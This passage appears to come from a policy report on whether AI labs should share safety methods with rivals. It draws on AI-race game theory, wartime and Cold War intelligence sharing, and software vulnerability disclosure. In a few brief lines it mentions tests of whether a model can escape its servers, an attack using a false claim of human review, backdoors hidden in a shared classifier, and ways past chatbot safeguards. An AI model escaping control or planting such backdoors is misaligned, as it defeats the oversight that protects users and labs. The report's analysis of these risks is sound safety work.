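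The two models differ mainly in what they assume safety work does. Fudenberg and Koh assume it makes the cautious option faster, while Stafford and colleagues assume it makes the reckless option less dangerous. A lab could ask which effect its own method would have for a partner. Even in the more hopeful model, racing can remain an equilibrium no matter how fast safety improves, because a firm that expects its rival to race may still do better by racing too.

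### Knowledge in exchange for restraint

A leader can also use the partner's gain from sharing as an incentive for the partner to stop racing. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the leading state shares one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between the two states stays the same. In return, the laggard does no research of its own and gives up the race to transformative AI, a breakthrough that would change the strategic situation. If either state breaks the deal, both go back to acting in their own interest, which usually means racing. Under the pact, the leader is sure to win, the laggard gets useful technology without having to develop it, and both avoid the accidents that the laggard's experiments would have caused.

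The pact sometimes works only when the gap between the leader and the laggard is neither too small nor too large, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect. In their example, both states keep to the pact when the laggard is two discoveries behind. At one discovery behind, the laggard has too good a chance of winning to give up. At three or more, the leader no longer fears the laggard enough to keep to the pact. When Stafford and Trager lowered the stakes by reducing the penalty for losing from 4 to 1, the pact failed at every gap because the leader had too little to fear from a race.

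If ordinary AI advances bring small benefits, the pact is less necessary, because a state that is far enough behind will either accept it or drop out of the race even without one. If the benefits are very large, both states race no matter how far apart they are.

Paying the laggard to stop racing can fail where sharing knowledge succeeds. A laggard that takes money and does no research falls further behind, until the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again, and this threat gives the leader a reason to keep its side of the deal.

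Some versions of the pact can work without monitoring. The cost of secret research, and the risk that an accident will reveal it, can deter the laggard from doing it. If the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, the leader can instead hand over one item at fixed intervals. Either arrangement works only for certain costs and probabilities.

Stafford and Trager's draft draws on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promised not to build them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. Their model assumes that shared technology never causes an accident when the laggard uses it, and it doesn't include safety research. A classifier alone is probably not enough to persuade a partner to give up a race. Still, their reasoning suggests sending a partner regular updates instead of a single file, since the sharer can stop the updates if the partner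 breaks its promises.

### What the partner learns about the sharer's progress

Sharing a safety method can reveal how capable its owner's models are. If a lab shares a detailed test of whether a model can escape from its servers, the partner may infer that the lab has a model that might be able to. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models whether revealing capabilities makes a race safer.

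Two states race to develop a technology. Each has a research capability x and gives up some performance, s, to make its technology safer, so its performance in the race is x − s. If it wins, its chance of causing a disaster is 1 − s. The result also depends on decisiveness, which is how reliably a small lead in performance wins the race.

Suppose the slightest lead is enough to win, enmity is 0.9 and both states know each other's capability. The leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by 0.9, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.9, it chooses complete safety. With a lead of 0.09, it chooses a safety level of 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster. Revealing capabilities therefore reduces risk if the states turn out to be far apart and greatly increases it if they turn out to be close.

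On average, open information is safer than secrecy when decisiveness is low and more dangerous when it is high. In the main simulation, the two are equally risky at a decisiveness of about 6, where a performance lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues think decisiveness rises as researchers learn what a technology requires, so openness would be safer early in a race and secrecy would be safer near the end.

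The missile race of the late 1950s illustrates the danger of secrecy. The United States believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and hurriedly built intercontinental missiles. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Revealing a capability can also start a race, as Sputnik did when it showed the Americans that the Soviet Union was ahead but within reach.

These cases fit the model, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to illustrate it, so they are a weak test of it. The model also assumes that a unit of safety always reduces performance by one unit, but sharing a ready-made safety method would change that trade-off. Nobody can yet measure the decisiveness of the AI race, so a lab following the advice to be open early and secretive later can't tell when to switch.

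A lab and its partner don't necessarily become safer by revealing a little more about their progress. The earlier *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms deciding when to stop developing a dangerous technology for good. Each learns that the other has stopped only after a delay. When the firms moderately trust each other, shortening the delay can at first make things worse, because each has less to lose by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped. They can both stop early again only once the delay is short enough.

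### The number of competitors

A competitor that receives a finished classifier saves money and staff time, which it can spend on more safety or more speed. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies how firms divide limited resources between safety and speed while competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work. It finds that having more firms increases both speed and the danger of catastrophe. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the danger depends on how many firms there are.

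Below a critical number of firms, each expects to gain from reaching AGI, and extra resources can make the race safer. Above that number, firms expect AGI to do them more harm than good but race anyway. University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains that a firm that stays out would still suffer from a rival's catastrophe, so it may as well try to win. In this case, extra resources make a catastrophe more likely. A labour-saving safety method might therefore help in an industry of three labs but do harm in one of ten. The real critical number is unknown, and a safety method differs from general resources because part of its value can't be put to other uses.

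More safety work without a slowdown could greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe but still leave most of it, according to a calibrated model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026). The model considers three labs in the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses the best human experts. If the labs race, this period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. A common rule on research would extend it to 69 months and cut the chance to 4.1%. If every lab instead keeps racing but raises the share of its computing power spent on safety from 5% to 25%, the chance falls to 53.6%.

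Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so these figures are assumptions, not estimates. The fitted model can't explain the assumed speed of the race if the full-speed period is shorter than about 13 months, or if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%.

One of Gan's results counts against treating G as a harm. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead and each would bear all the danger its own research added, so all of them would slow to the pace a common rule would set. Gan points out that real labs publish late and withhold some findings, and that foreign rivals read what they publish. Privately giving one competitor a capability advantage is even further from the case this result describes.

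Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm credibly commits to more safety and less speed, its rivals should slow down too. In Gan's model the rivals slow only part of the way, so one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) add in *AI Safety and Competition* that premature launches become more likely as firms' technologies become more alike, though firms may also hold back to learn from a rival's experiments. If that is right, a safety component that every lab copies could make premature launches more likely, in addition to giving the labs the same blind spots.

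### People in a simulated race

Most of these conclusions come from equations about perfectly rational players. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how real people behave. Pairs of volunteers played online, each running a company that chose Safe or Unsafe development every round. Safe moved the company forward one step, and Unsafe moved it one and a half. After the fifth round, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The company in front at the end won 100 points, and the two split the prize if they tied.

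Unsafe also earned more points in each round, but a player's risk of a setback rose in proportion to how often they had chosen it, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. A player who won or tied for first place could lose everything to a setback.

In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 points each. If both always choose Unsafe, they earn 68 each, but with a maximum risk of 90% their expected score is only 6.8. A player who always chooses Safe against an opponent who always chooses Unsafe gets 5.4. Both players do far better if both choose Safe, but a player who alone chooses Safe does slightly worse than if both choose Unsafe.

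Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. In further analysis, they found that players tended to copy recklessness. When two players were level and one had just played Safe, that player's odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe as if the opponent had chosen Safe. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but this result is weaker and was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis.

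The first failed prediction slightly favors sharing. If risk compensation were strong, players with a maximum risk of 60% should have been noticeably more reckless than those facing 90%, and they weren't. But players in every group chose Unsafe often, so they had limited room to become more reckless, much like companies at the limit of performance. Through copying, a method that persuades one competitor to behave more safely might make others more careful too, but a competitor that uses it to speed up could lead others to do the same.

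The evidence is still thin. The analysis of later rounds covers 338 people, 44% from South Africa, in a short game where a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risks. The findings about copying and falling behind came from analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned in advance, and a player's earlier moves influence the opponent's, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) repeated the game with leading language models, which followed more extreme policies than people did. Players in the original game could not give an opponent a device that made Unsafe development less dangerous. Adding that option would be fairly easy, and comparing players' behavior before and after they received the device would give a first direct estimate of c.

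## How do intelligence services share with partners they do not fully trust?

Making a leak less likely can make sharing worthwhile even with a partner that will respond by taking more risks. Intelligence services have worked on reducing the chance of leaks for far longer than AI labs have. Some of their partners are openly hostile. The Congressional Research Service's *United States Foreign Intelligence Relationships* mentions American ties with adversaries over single issues that worry both sides.

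### Sources and methods

A service that shares a secret often worries more about revealing how it got the secret than about the secret itself. If it publishes an intercepted phone call, the speakers will change phones, and if it repeats something that only four people heard, the one who passed it on may be identified and sent to prison. Services call this the problem of sources and methods.

In October 1962 the United States published aerial photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba. They proved that the Soviet Union had broken its word and helped unite other countries against it. But the CIA warned in a March 1963 memo, quoted in Carnegie and Carson's *Secrets in Global Governance*, that the Soviets "will know exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future". Its director also circulated a study concluding that the disclosures had damaged American intelligence collection. In the 1990s Germany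 released drone photographs of mass graves in the former Yugoslavia, and Serbian leaders then destroyed the graves.

Disclosure does little harm if the target already knows about the method, would lose too much by hiding from it, or will soon learn of it anyway. But a service can also reveal a method without disclosing it, by acting on what it knows. When British codebreakers learned the route of an Axis convoy in the Mediterranean, the British often sent an aircraft over the convoy before attacking, so that the crews would think the aircraft had found them. A June 1943 agreement between Britain and the United States (U.S. Department of Defense, 1943) required both sides to disguise the origin of such intelligence whenever they acted on it. Each also had to tell the other immediately about any sign that an enemy had compromised a code.

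### Four controls on one intercepted call

Suppose an agency intercepts a call in which a general orders an attack on a neighbouring country. The agency has four ways to control what happens to the transcript.

Intelligence services start with need-to-know, which means showing the transcript of a call, for example, only to people whose work requires it. This limits how much one careless or disloyal employee can give away. But if an agency restricts access too much, the one analyst who would have understood the call may never see the transcript. The official inquiry into the attacks of 11 September 2001 found this fault throughout American intelligence.

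Need-to-know can also fail because the technical staff who run classified networks may have access to intelligence they don't need. Jack Teixeira, a 21-year-old in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, had a technical support job that gave him access to top-secret networks. He posted classified documents to a group of online friends, and the documents spread across the internet in 2023. The leak harmed Ukraine by revealing weaknesses in its air defences, although Ukraine had no say in who could read the documents. It also showed that the United States had been spying on allies. An Air Force investigation found that colleagues had noticed Teixeira looking at intelligence he didn't need, and that some of his superiors had failed to report it properly. A court sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

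Under originator control, anyone holding a transcript must ask the agency that produced it before showing it to someone new, even in another department of the same government. The agency therefore knows who is supposed to have the transcript and can judge each new recipient separately. But an official who wants to warn an embassy at night may have to wait for approval, and the agency may refuse out of rivalry or embarrassment. The restriction is also only a marking on the page, so a disloyal reader can ignore it.

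The third-party rule applies the same idea between countries. A partner service that receives the transcript may not pass it to anyone else without the sender's consent. Otherwise, sharing with one ally could mean sharing with all of that ally's allies. Britain and the United States had an understanding of this kind during the Second World War and later formalized it, according to an old top-secret report released by the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency. The report found no sign in the records that anyone in Washington had told an outsider what a message contained, but did not rule it out. The rule is hard to enforce because a breach may leave no trace.

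The agency can also write a sanitised version, which gives the conclusion and hides the source. For example, the transcript of a general's phone call becomes "an attack is likely within a week". If this leaks, the general learns that somebody expects the attack, but not that his phone is tapped.

Carnegie and Carson explain why sharing only sanitised conclusions often fails. The missing details may be the ones the recipient needs. For example, peacekeepers who hear only that someone broke a ceasefire can't check the claim or look for more evidence. The sender also usually wants something, so a recipient who can't see the evidence has good reason to suspect manipulation. Even a sanitised conclusion can be so precise or so prompt that it could have come from only one source. Britain had all of these problems when it tried to warn Stalin.

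### What Britain told Stalin

During the Second World War, codebreakers at Bletchley Park read a large amount of German radio traffic enciphered on the Enigma machine. If Germany had found out, it could have changed its ciphers and cut off Britain's best source. In the spring of 1941, the decrypts showed that Germany was preparing to attack the Soviet Union, then Germany's partner.

Churchill warned Stalin on 3 April. As Churchill's biographer Martin Gilbert (2011) recounts, the message attributed the news to "a trusted agent". It said that Germany had begun moving three armoured divisions from Romania to southern Poland, then stopped when a coup in Belgrade upset its plans. Stalin did not reply. Britain sent several more warnings, including a message to Moscow of 10 June that listed the German units on the Soviet border. The invasion on 22 June still caught the Red Army unprepared.

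The invented agent kept the Enigma source secret, but gave Stalin little reason to believe a government that badly wanted Germany to have another enemy. Revealing the real source might not have persuaded him either, since he also dismissed warnings from his own spies.

After Germany invaded the Soviet Union, Churchill agreed to send Moscow summaries of decrypted German messages, "providing no risks are run". In mid-July Stewart Menzies, the head of the British secret service, objected to passing on one decrypt about operations planned for 16 July, because no human agent could have obtained it in time. He had its gist mixed with other material instead. British officers told the Russians that they had a source in Berlin who occasionally saw operational plans. Menzies also refused to identify individual German units, in case this made the Russians suspicious, although Britain had sent them a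 list of such units five weeks earlier.

That month Britain also learned from Enigma that Germany was reading some Soviet air force and naval messages, and it told Moscow. This helped the Soviet Union and probably protected Enigma too, since Germany might otherwise have intercepted British warnings as Soviet officers passed them on. If Germany had begun to suspect that its ciphers were broken, Britain might well have learned this from the decrypts. Few sharers have that advantage. A lab, for example, can't read the messages of people who may have stolen its classifier.

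The warnings became very valuable. In September 1941 Britain sent nine in about five days about the coming assault on Moscow, and in 1943 it described German preparations at Kursk two months before the battle. Gilbert writes that Soviet commanders acted on every warning based on Enigma, which seems too strong. The cover story eventually failed because John Cairncross, a Soviet agent who worked at Bletchley Park in 1942 and 1943, was smuggling out the decrypts themselves. Menzies could not have prevented this by editing the messages more carefully.

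### Partners who may defect

The recipient of a secret takes a risk too, because the secret may be false. In *Defection and Hierarchy in International Intelligence Sharing*, the political scientist James Igoe Walsh uses "defection" for betrayal by either side. A sender can invent intelligence, exaggerate how good its source is, or hold back facts that would lead the recipient to a decision the sender doesn't want. A recipient can pass a secret on deliberately, or lose it because a foreign spy works in its offices.

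In most areas, a country that cheats on an agreement risks its reputation. That risk is a weak deterrent in intelligence sharing, because a country that publicly accuses its partner reveals something about what they were sharing. Walsh describes five other ways to make defection less likely or less damaging.

- Partners can share only where their interests agree. During the Cold War the United States and China exchanged signals intelligence on the Soviet Union, which both feared.
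- They can specify what each will share, so that both recognise a breach.
- They can monitor each other, for example by asking for the raw material behind a conclusion or placing staff in each other's offices.
- They can punish a breach, usually by stopping money or intelligence.
- A stronger partner can retrain or reorganise the weaker one's service.

Monitoring, punishment and reorganisation can give one partner authority over the other, an arrangement Walsh calls hierarchy. The weaker partner loses independence, and the stronger one has to pay for the supervision and offer benefits in return. Walsh expects countries to accept this arrangement when both have a lot to gain, defection would do serious harm and supervision is affordable. He therefore expects some sharing even between countries that distrust each other.

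His clearest case is West Germany. After the Second World War, Reinhard Gehlen, who had run the German army's intelligence on the eastern front, rebuilt a spy service under American supervision. The Americans needed its knowledge of Soviet forces, but feared that Soviet agents had infiltrated it and that former Nazis on its staff were open to blackmail. The CIA therefore paid a large part of the service's bills, posted its own people in every department and received every report. It also chose what the service should investigate and demanded the names of its staff. American army intelligence secretly watched the organisation from outside. Direct control ended only after West Germany joined NATO in 1955.

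Even this much supervision failed to catch Heinz Felfe, a former SS officer who spied for the Soviet Union throughout his time in Gehlen's organisation. He joined in 1951 and rose to run its counter-espionage against the Soviets before the West Germans arrested him in 1961. The CIA had won the right to know who worked for Gehlen, but the Americans had stopped insisting on thorough checks for Nazi war criminals, and dozens of former Gestapo and SS security men joined.

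### The Five Eyes

Britain and the United States made their wartime cooperation permanent in 1946 with what became the UKUSA agreement. With Canada, Australia and New Zealand, they form the Five Eyes, who share most of their signals intelligence by default. Exceptions include commercial matters and material from another country. Walsh quotes American officials in 1945 who credited the wartime partnership with close collaboration on "cryptanalytic techniques and procedures", so the two countries were exchanging codebreaking methods as well as results.

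The United States exercised much less control over Britain than over West Germany because the United States and Britain wanted similar things. The two partners still used common security procedures, code words and training, and limited who could see shared material inside each government. The United States also paid more than its share and stationed staff at British sites, where they saw most of the raw intercepts. Walsh had to infer some of this because the agreement was still secret. The agreement's text, published in 2010, confirms that neither country could act with a third party on signals intelligence without the other's agreement.

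Around 1950, Soviet agents were found to have been working in the British government and British science. The United States kept sharing with Britain. Walsh's explanation is that American officials assumed the Soviet Union had penetrated their own government about as deeply, so a spy in London might reveal little that a spy in Washington had not already revealed. A spy in Gehlen's organisation, however, could betray material that existed nowhere else. This fits the decision rule given earlier, in which only the leak probability that sharing *adds* counts against it. By the same reasoning, a lab with poor security has less to lose by sharing with another careless lab, though it would do better to fix its security.

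Walsh later extended this work to more countries in a book. *The International Politics of Intelligence Sharing* (Webb, 2010), a review of the book for a CIA journal, reports mixed support for its four hypotheses. France fits the theory, since the United States saw little to gain from sharing with it, doubted its reliability and shared little. Webb is less convinced by hierarchy. If the United States badly needs something that only a few countries can provide, those countries may have the stronger position despite the United States' wealth. Walsh concedes that the occupation made West German intelligence easy to control. No AI lab has that kind of power over a competitor, and few would let a rival post staff in every department.

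### Ukraine before and after the invasion

In the months before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, the United States and Britain published an unusual amount of intelligence on Russian plans. They hoped to rally their allies and to discredit any excuse for war that Russia might invent. They also gave allied governments more detail in private.

Many partners still didn't believe that Russia would launch a full invasion, partly because they remembered American claims about weapons in Iraq. On 3 February, the State Department said that Russia was planning to film a fake attack as a pretext, and a reporter repeatedly asked for evidence. The spokesman replied, in effect, that the declassified statement was the evidence. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to leave by road. The American warning was correct, but sanitised intelligence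 wasn't enough to make it convincing.

After Russia invaded Ukraine, the United States gave Ukraine large amounts of intelligence, including some that helped it find Russian targets. In early March 2025, a few days after presidents Trump and Zelensky quarrelled in front of cameras at the White House, the United States paused both intelligence sharing and military aid. It resumed both on 11 March, when Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire.

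The United States paused intelligence sharing to get concessions from Ukraine on how to end the war, not because Ukraine had leaked anything. Walsh describes cutting off intelligence as one punishment for defection, but a sender can use the same threat to get something unrelated to any defection. A lab that depends on a classifier a competitor runs over a network would face a similar risk, because the competitor could switch it off during a commercial dispute.

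### International bodies that keep secrets

Sometimes a state wants to share a finding with countries it would never trust with the details. It may want the world to act against a rival that is secretly building a nuclear plant, but not want to reveal how it knows about the plant. Carnegie and Carson's *Secrets in Global Governance* calls this a disclosure dilemma. Telling only close allies often isn't enough. In one of the book's examples, the United States might trust Britain and Australia with raw intelligence about a nuclear programme, but also need the votes of Ghana and Estonia.

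The proposed solution is an international body that keeps sensitive evidence secret. The state shows its evidence to a few of the body's staff, who compare it with other sources and perhaps send inspectors. The body then publishes its conclusions without the sensitive details. This addresses both weaknesses of sanitised versions, because experts with less at stake have seen the evidence and can use its details. But states have to believe that the body is impartial and can keep a secret.

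The tribunal for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia had trouble getting American intelligence until it adopted rules to protect confidential material. The United States then provided evidence that helped to indict senior leaders, including Slobodan Milošević. Carnegie and Carson estimate that almost half of international organisations have some system for protecting confidential material. Officials told them that leaks were rare, although officials who run these systems have an interest in saying so. One official admitted that member states expected a few countries to hack into some of the systems. States still used the systems because they kept everyone else out.

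The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, is the best-studied case. In 1991 its inspectors found a large secret weapons programme in Iraq that they had missed because they visited only the sites Iraq declared. That October its director, Hans Blix, asked the US Senate for satellite intelligence and proposed a special unit to receive it (Blix 1991, *Statement by IAEA Director General Hans Blix on IAEA Inspections in Iraq*). The agency began to accept intelligence from its members. *Nuclear Proliferation* (Carnegie and Carson 2020) compared disclosures over time and examined every known proliferation case. It found that better protection of secrets led states to share more intelligence and was followed by fewer suspected nuclear facilities.

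The second result is harder to interpret, because Carnegie and Carson say that the end of the Cold War made the agency's reforms possible, and it may also have reduced proliferation in other ways. Blix's memories complicate the first result. In *Oral History Interview with Hans Blix* (Blix and Onderco, 2016), he recalls that little intelligence reached the agency before he left in 1997, and that it came in quantity only under his successors. States may need their secrets protected before they will share them, but that protection doesn't seem to have produced much sharing for several years.

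Hans Blix, who led the United Nations inspections in Iraq before the 2003 war, wanted "one-way traffic", with states giving the inspection agency tips and getting only its public findings in return. He also thought intelligence services had no scruples about misleading inspectors. His teams in Iraq visited about three dozen sites that intelligence services had suggested. They found no banned weapons at any of them, which showed how poor the tips were but did not prevent the war.

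Even a body that can keep secrets can't make anyone share them. According to Ethics & International Affairs' *Briefly Noted* (2021), a review of Carnegie and Carson's book, the United States has given the IAEA the most intelligence of any country, which has directed more scrutiny towards Iran than towards Pakistan, an American ally. If AI labs reported dangerous incidents to a common body, each might likewise disclose more about its competitors' failures than its own.

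### Conclusions and methods

Intelligence services share conclusions so that they can keep their methods secret. A Soviet general could use a warning about 16 July without knowing anything about codebreaking. But a lab that wants to make a competitor safer usually has to share the method itself, or at least find a way for the competitor to use it without seeing how it works, because a sanitised version, such as the news that the lab has an excellent classifier, leaves out what the competitor needs.

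Some AI safety information resembles intelligence. A lab can tell a competitor that a known criminal group is opening accounts, or that the competitor's model failed a test, without explaining how it found out. Need-to-know and the third-party rule suit this kind of warning, and a government testing institute could act as the vault. But a warning about an attack may be impossible to sanitise. Describing the false claim of human review clearly enough for Anthropic's engineers to fix the flaw would also have meant describing the attack.

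The closest precedent for sharing methods is the exchange of codebreaking techniques between Britain and the United States, not the warnings to Stalin. Those two countries had similar aims, common security rules and staff at each other's sites. By that standard, a careless competitor should get no safety methods at all. That standard is sensible for a working attack or a classifier's exact settings, but much too strict for a rule that two employees must approve every copy of a model's weights.

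A lab also has less power than an intelligence service to punish a partner by ending the relationship, because intelligence goes out of date quickly. The decrypt about 16 July was of little use on 17 July, and within days the 2025 pause left Ukraine without fresh American information about Russian movements. A competitor that a lab cuts off still has the last classifier it received, which may work well for months.

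Recipients can, however, check an AI method more easily than a piece of intelligence. Stalin had no way to test the "trusted agent", but a competitor can run a classifier on its own traffic and count how many dangerous requests it catches and how many harmless ones it blocks. This test would expose an exaggerated claim within days, though it might not reveal a backdoor the sender had hidden in the classifier.

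## What has vulnerability disclosure shown about leaks and delay?

Intelligence services rarely say how often their shared secrets leak. Software security has better records because many flaws eventually become public and someone records the dates. Researchers, software makers and governments have argued for more than thirty years about whom to tell first about a flaw and how long to wait before telling everyone else.

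A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an outsider make a program do something its maker never intended, such as reveal a password. An exploit is code that takes advantage of the flaw, and a proof of concept is working code that demonstrates an attacker could do so. A flaw is a zero-day if the program's maker has had no time to fix it, usually because the maker doesn't know about it.

### From secrecy to the 90-day deadline

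In the early days of the internet, someone who found a software flaw usually told the program's maker, or an American clearing house called the CERT Coordination Center, and then waited. Makers who expected the flaw to stay secret had little reason to hurry, and some did nothing for years. Frustrated researchers turned to full disclosure, publishing everything at once, often on the mailing list Bugtraq, which began in 1993. This embarrassed makers into writing patches, but it also gave attackers instructions before customers had any protection. In Swire's model, full disclosure released information that helped both attackers and defenders a lot.

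Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which the person who finds a flaw tells the product's maker privately, then publishes after a fix or a deadline. Until then the flaw is under embargo, meaning only chosen recipients may be told about it. Without a deadline, the maker could extend the embargo forever by not fixing the flaw.

The CERT Coordination Center set its deadline at 45 days in 2000. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to makers, allowed six months from 2010. In 2014 Google formed Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in everybody's software, and gave makers 90 days. Many other researchers adopted the same figure. It was a judgement about how long a competent maker needs, and no experiment showed that it was best.

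In December 2014, Google's Project Zero published a flaw in Windows when the 90 days ran out, although Microsoft had no patch ready. Two weeks later it published another, two days before Microsoft planned to release the fix, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. Microsoft complained that customers would suffer for the sake of a principle. Google then allowed up to 14 extra days if a patch was nearly ready, but otherwise kept the 90-day deadline.

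According to Google, some vendors took more than six months to fix a flaw when Project Zero began, but by 2019 vendors were fixing 97.7% of the flaws it reported within its disclosure deadline. The deadline probably explains some of this improvement. But vendors were also getting better at patching in general, and they may simply have prioritized Google's reports over others.

Project Zero later separated the news that a flaw exists from the details of how it works. Since 2021, it has normally waited 30 days after a timely patch before publishing the details, to give users time to install the patch. In 2025, it began announcing within a week of each report which product had a flaw, but nothing more.

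An AI lab that finds a way past a competitor's safeguards could also set a deadline for publishing it, which would give the lab some power over a careless competitor it can't otherwise supervise. But a deadline only makes sense if the competitor can repair the system. If the flaw is in a model file that strangers have already downloaded, publishing after 90 days mostly helps attackers.

Embargoes are harder to keep when many companies have to prepare repairs. In June 2017 researchers told Intel and other chip makers about flaws, later named Meltdown and Spectre, that affected most modern processors. The companies agreed to stay silent until 9 January 2018. The embargo ended six days early because outsiders noticed programmers making hurried changes to the open-source Linux operating system and worked out why, so no recipient had to leak the secret. The *Wall Street Journal* then reported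 that Intel had told some customers, including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba, before it told the US government. There was no public evidence that either company had passed the information on.

### How long does a flaw stay secret?

An embargo is much safer if nobody else is likely to find the flaw before it ends. Rediscovery, when someone else independently finds the same flaw, is hard to measure because spies and criminals don't announce the flaws they find. Two studies from 2017 tried to measure it using very different data.

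Ablon's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* reports research by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, on 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. The exploits came from a private group that RAND treated as a stand-in for a government's hackers. The flaws they used lasted an average of 6.9 years before becoming public. A quarter lasted less than about 18 months, and another quarter more than nine and a half years. In a typical 90-day period, outsiders found and disclosed 0.87% of the flaws the group was holding. The figure was 5.7% for a typical year and 40% for the whole 14 years.

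If flaws became public at a steady rate and lasted 6.9 years on average, about 13.5% would become public each year, which is higher than the yearly rate of 5.7%. The 5.7% is a median across many one-year periods, and each period included some flaws that the group had found shortly before it ended, which gave outsiders less time to find them. Someone planning to hold a single flaw for a full year should probably assume a risk above 5.7%.

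The other study originally found that 15% to 20% of flaws in Android, Chrome and Firefox were found by someone else within a year, as The Hill reported in *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*. But many of the duplicate reports for Chrome came from Google's own automatic testing system, or from one person reporting the same flaw twice. In *What You See Is What You Get*, Herr and Schneier (2017) admitted the error and withdrew an estimate of how many of the National Security Agency's secret flaws others would find, which they said had only been a thought experiment.

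Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) checked the records by hand and lowered the overall figure in *Taking Stock* to 12.7% of more than 2,600 flaws. The figure was 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. These percentages are the shares of flaws that at least two parties reported. They cover periods ranging from one year for Android to eight for Chrome, so they can't be compared directly with RAND's yearly rate.

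Even so, the studies do differ. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report, so roughly 6% or 7% of the Chrome flaws had a second finder within a month, compared with RAND's 0.87% in three months.

Much of the gap probably comes from differences in who was looking for flaws and which flaws they wanted. Herr and colleagues counted flaws that people had reported to makers, often for a reward, in some of the most closely examined programs. RAND's group kept flaws in order to use them, so it had reason to prefer ones that others would miss. Its collection also covered products from 64 makers, and some of those products attracted far fewer researchers than Chrome does.

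Neither study measures how often a hostile service finds the same flaw and keeps it secret, which is what matters most to a government. RAND could compare its private collection only with public knowledge. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that this comparison answers a different question from how often adversaries find the same flaws in secret. Ablon says the results apply only to similar collections. Comparing several private collections would be ideal, according to Ablon, but their owners are unlikely to volunteer them.

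A lab can still ask which set of flaws its secret resembles. A way past a popular chatbot's safeguards is more like a flaw in Chrome, since thousands of people are attacking the same product, some of them for a reward. A gap in an internal monitor that outsiders never see is more like the flaws in RAND's collection, so the lab can take longer to tell its partners about it.

### Has AI shortened these times?

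RAND's data end in 2016, when people did most of the searching for flaws. More recent figures instead measure the time between the announcement of a flaw and its first known use. The security firm Mandiant put the average at 63 days for 2018 and 2019, and at five days for 2023. Most of that fall came before AI models were good at finding flaws, so AI can't be the main cause. VulnCheck, another security firm, keeps a list of exploited flaws. It found that 32% of those in the first half of 2025 were exploited on or before the day of publication, up from 24% in 2024. Attackers may have become faster, or defenders may have become better at noticing attacks.

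AI has also found a flaw that attackers already knew about in at least one case. In July 2025 Google said its AI agent Big Sleep had found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, that only attackers had known about and were preparing to use. Google's intelligence staff had given the agent clues, so the rediscovery wasn't fully independent.

In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The warning was a forecast, and some of the signatories sell protection against such attacks.

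A better reason to expect secrets to last less time is that people can now search for flaws with the same AI models. The older studies counted human finders with different habits and skills, but two people who give the same model the same program are likely to find many of the same flaws. Thousands of people can do this in the same week after a new model comes out, so the chance of rediscovery may jump with each release instead of building up slowly over the years. A lab that holds a secret flaw could run the newest public models on the same code to see whether they find it, which would be a better guide than any average from 2017.

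### Keep it or report it

A government that finds a flaw in a popular program can report it, which protects its citizens, or keep it for spying. The United States decides through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in November 2017. An agency that finds a new flaw submits it to a secretariat run by the National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. Other agencies have five working days to say whether they object to the recommended decision. If they can't agree, a board drawn from ten departments and agencies, including the Treasury, the Commerce Department and the CIA, decides by majority vote.

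The board considers how widely people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, whether the maker can patch the flaw, how useful the flaw is for intelligence, and how likely others are to find it. If the board chooses disclosure, the government tries to tell the maker within seven working days. If the board chooses secrecy, it reviews the decision every year.

The process has a large exception. The government may be unable to disclose a flaw that it got from a foreign partner or private seller under a confidentiality agreement. This is another case of the third-party rule, and it can leave the public exposed to a flaw that two governments know about.

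In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review. The government disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, according to an official report, including ten it had kept secret after earlier reviews. Neither figure measures how dangerous the remaining flaws are. An agency could disclose 91 minor flaws, keep the nine most dangerous secret, and still accurately report that it had disclosed 91%.

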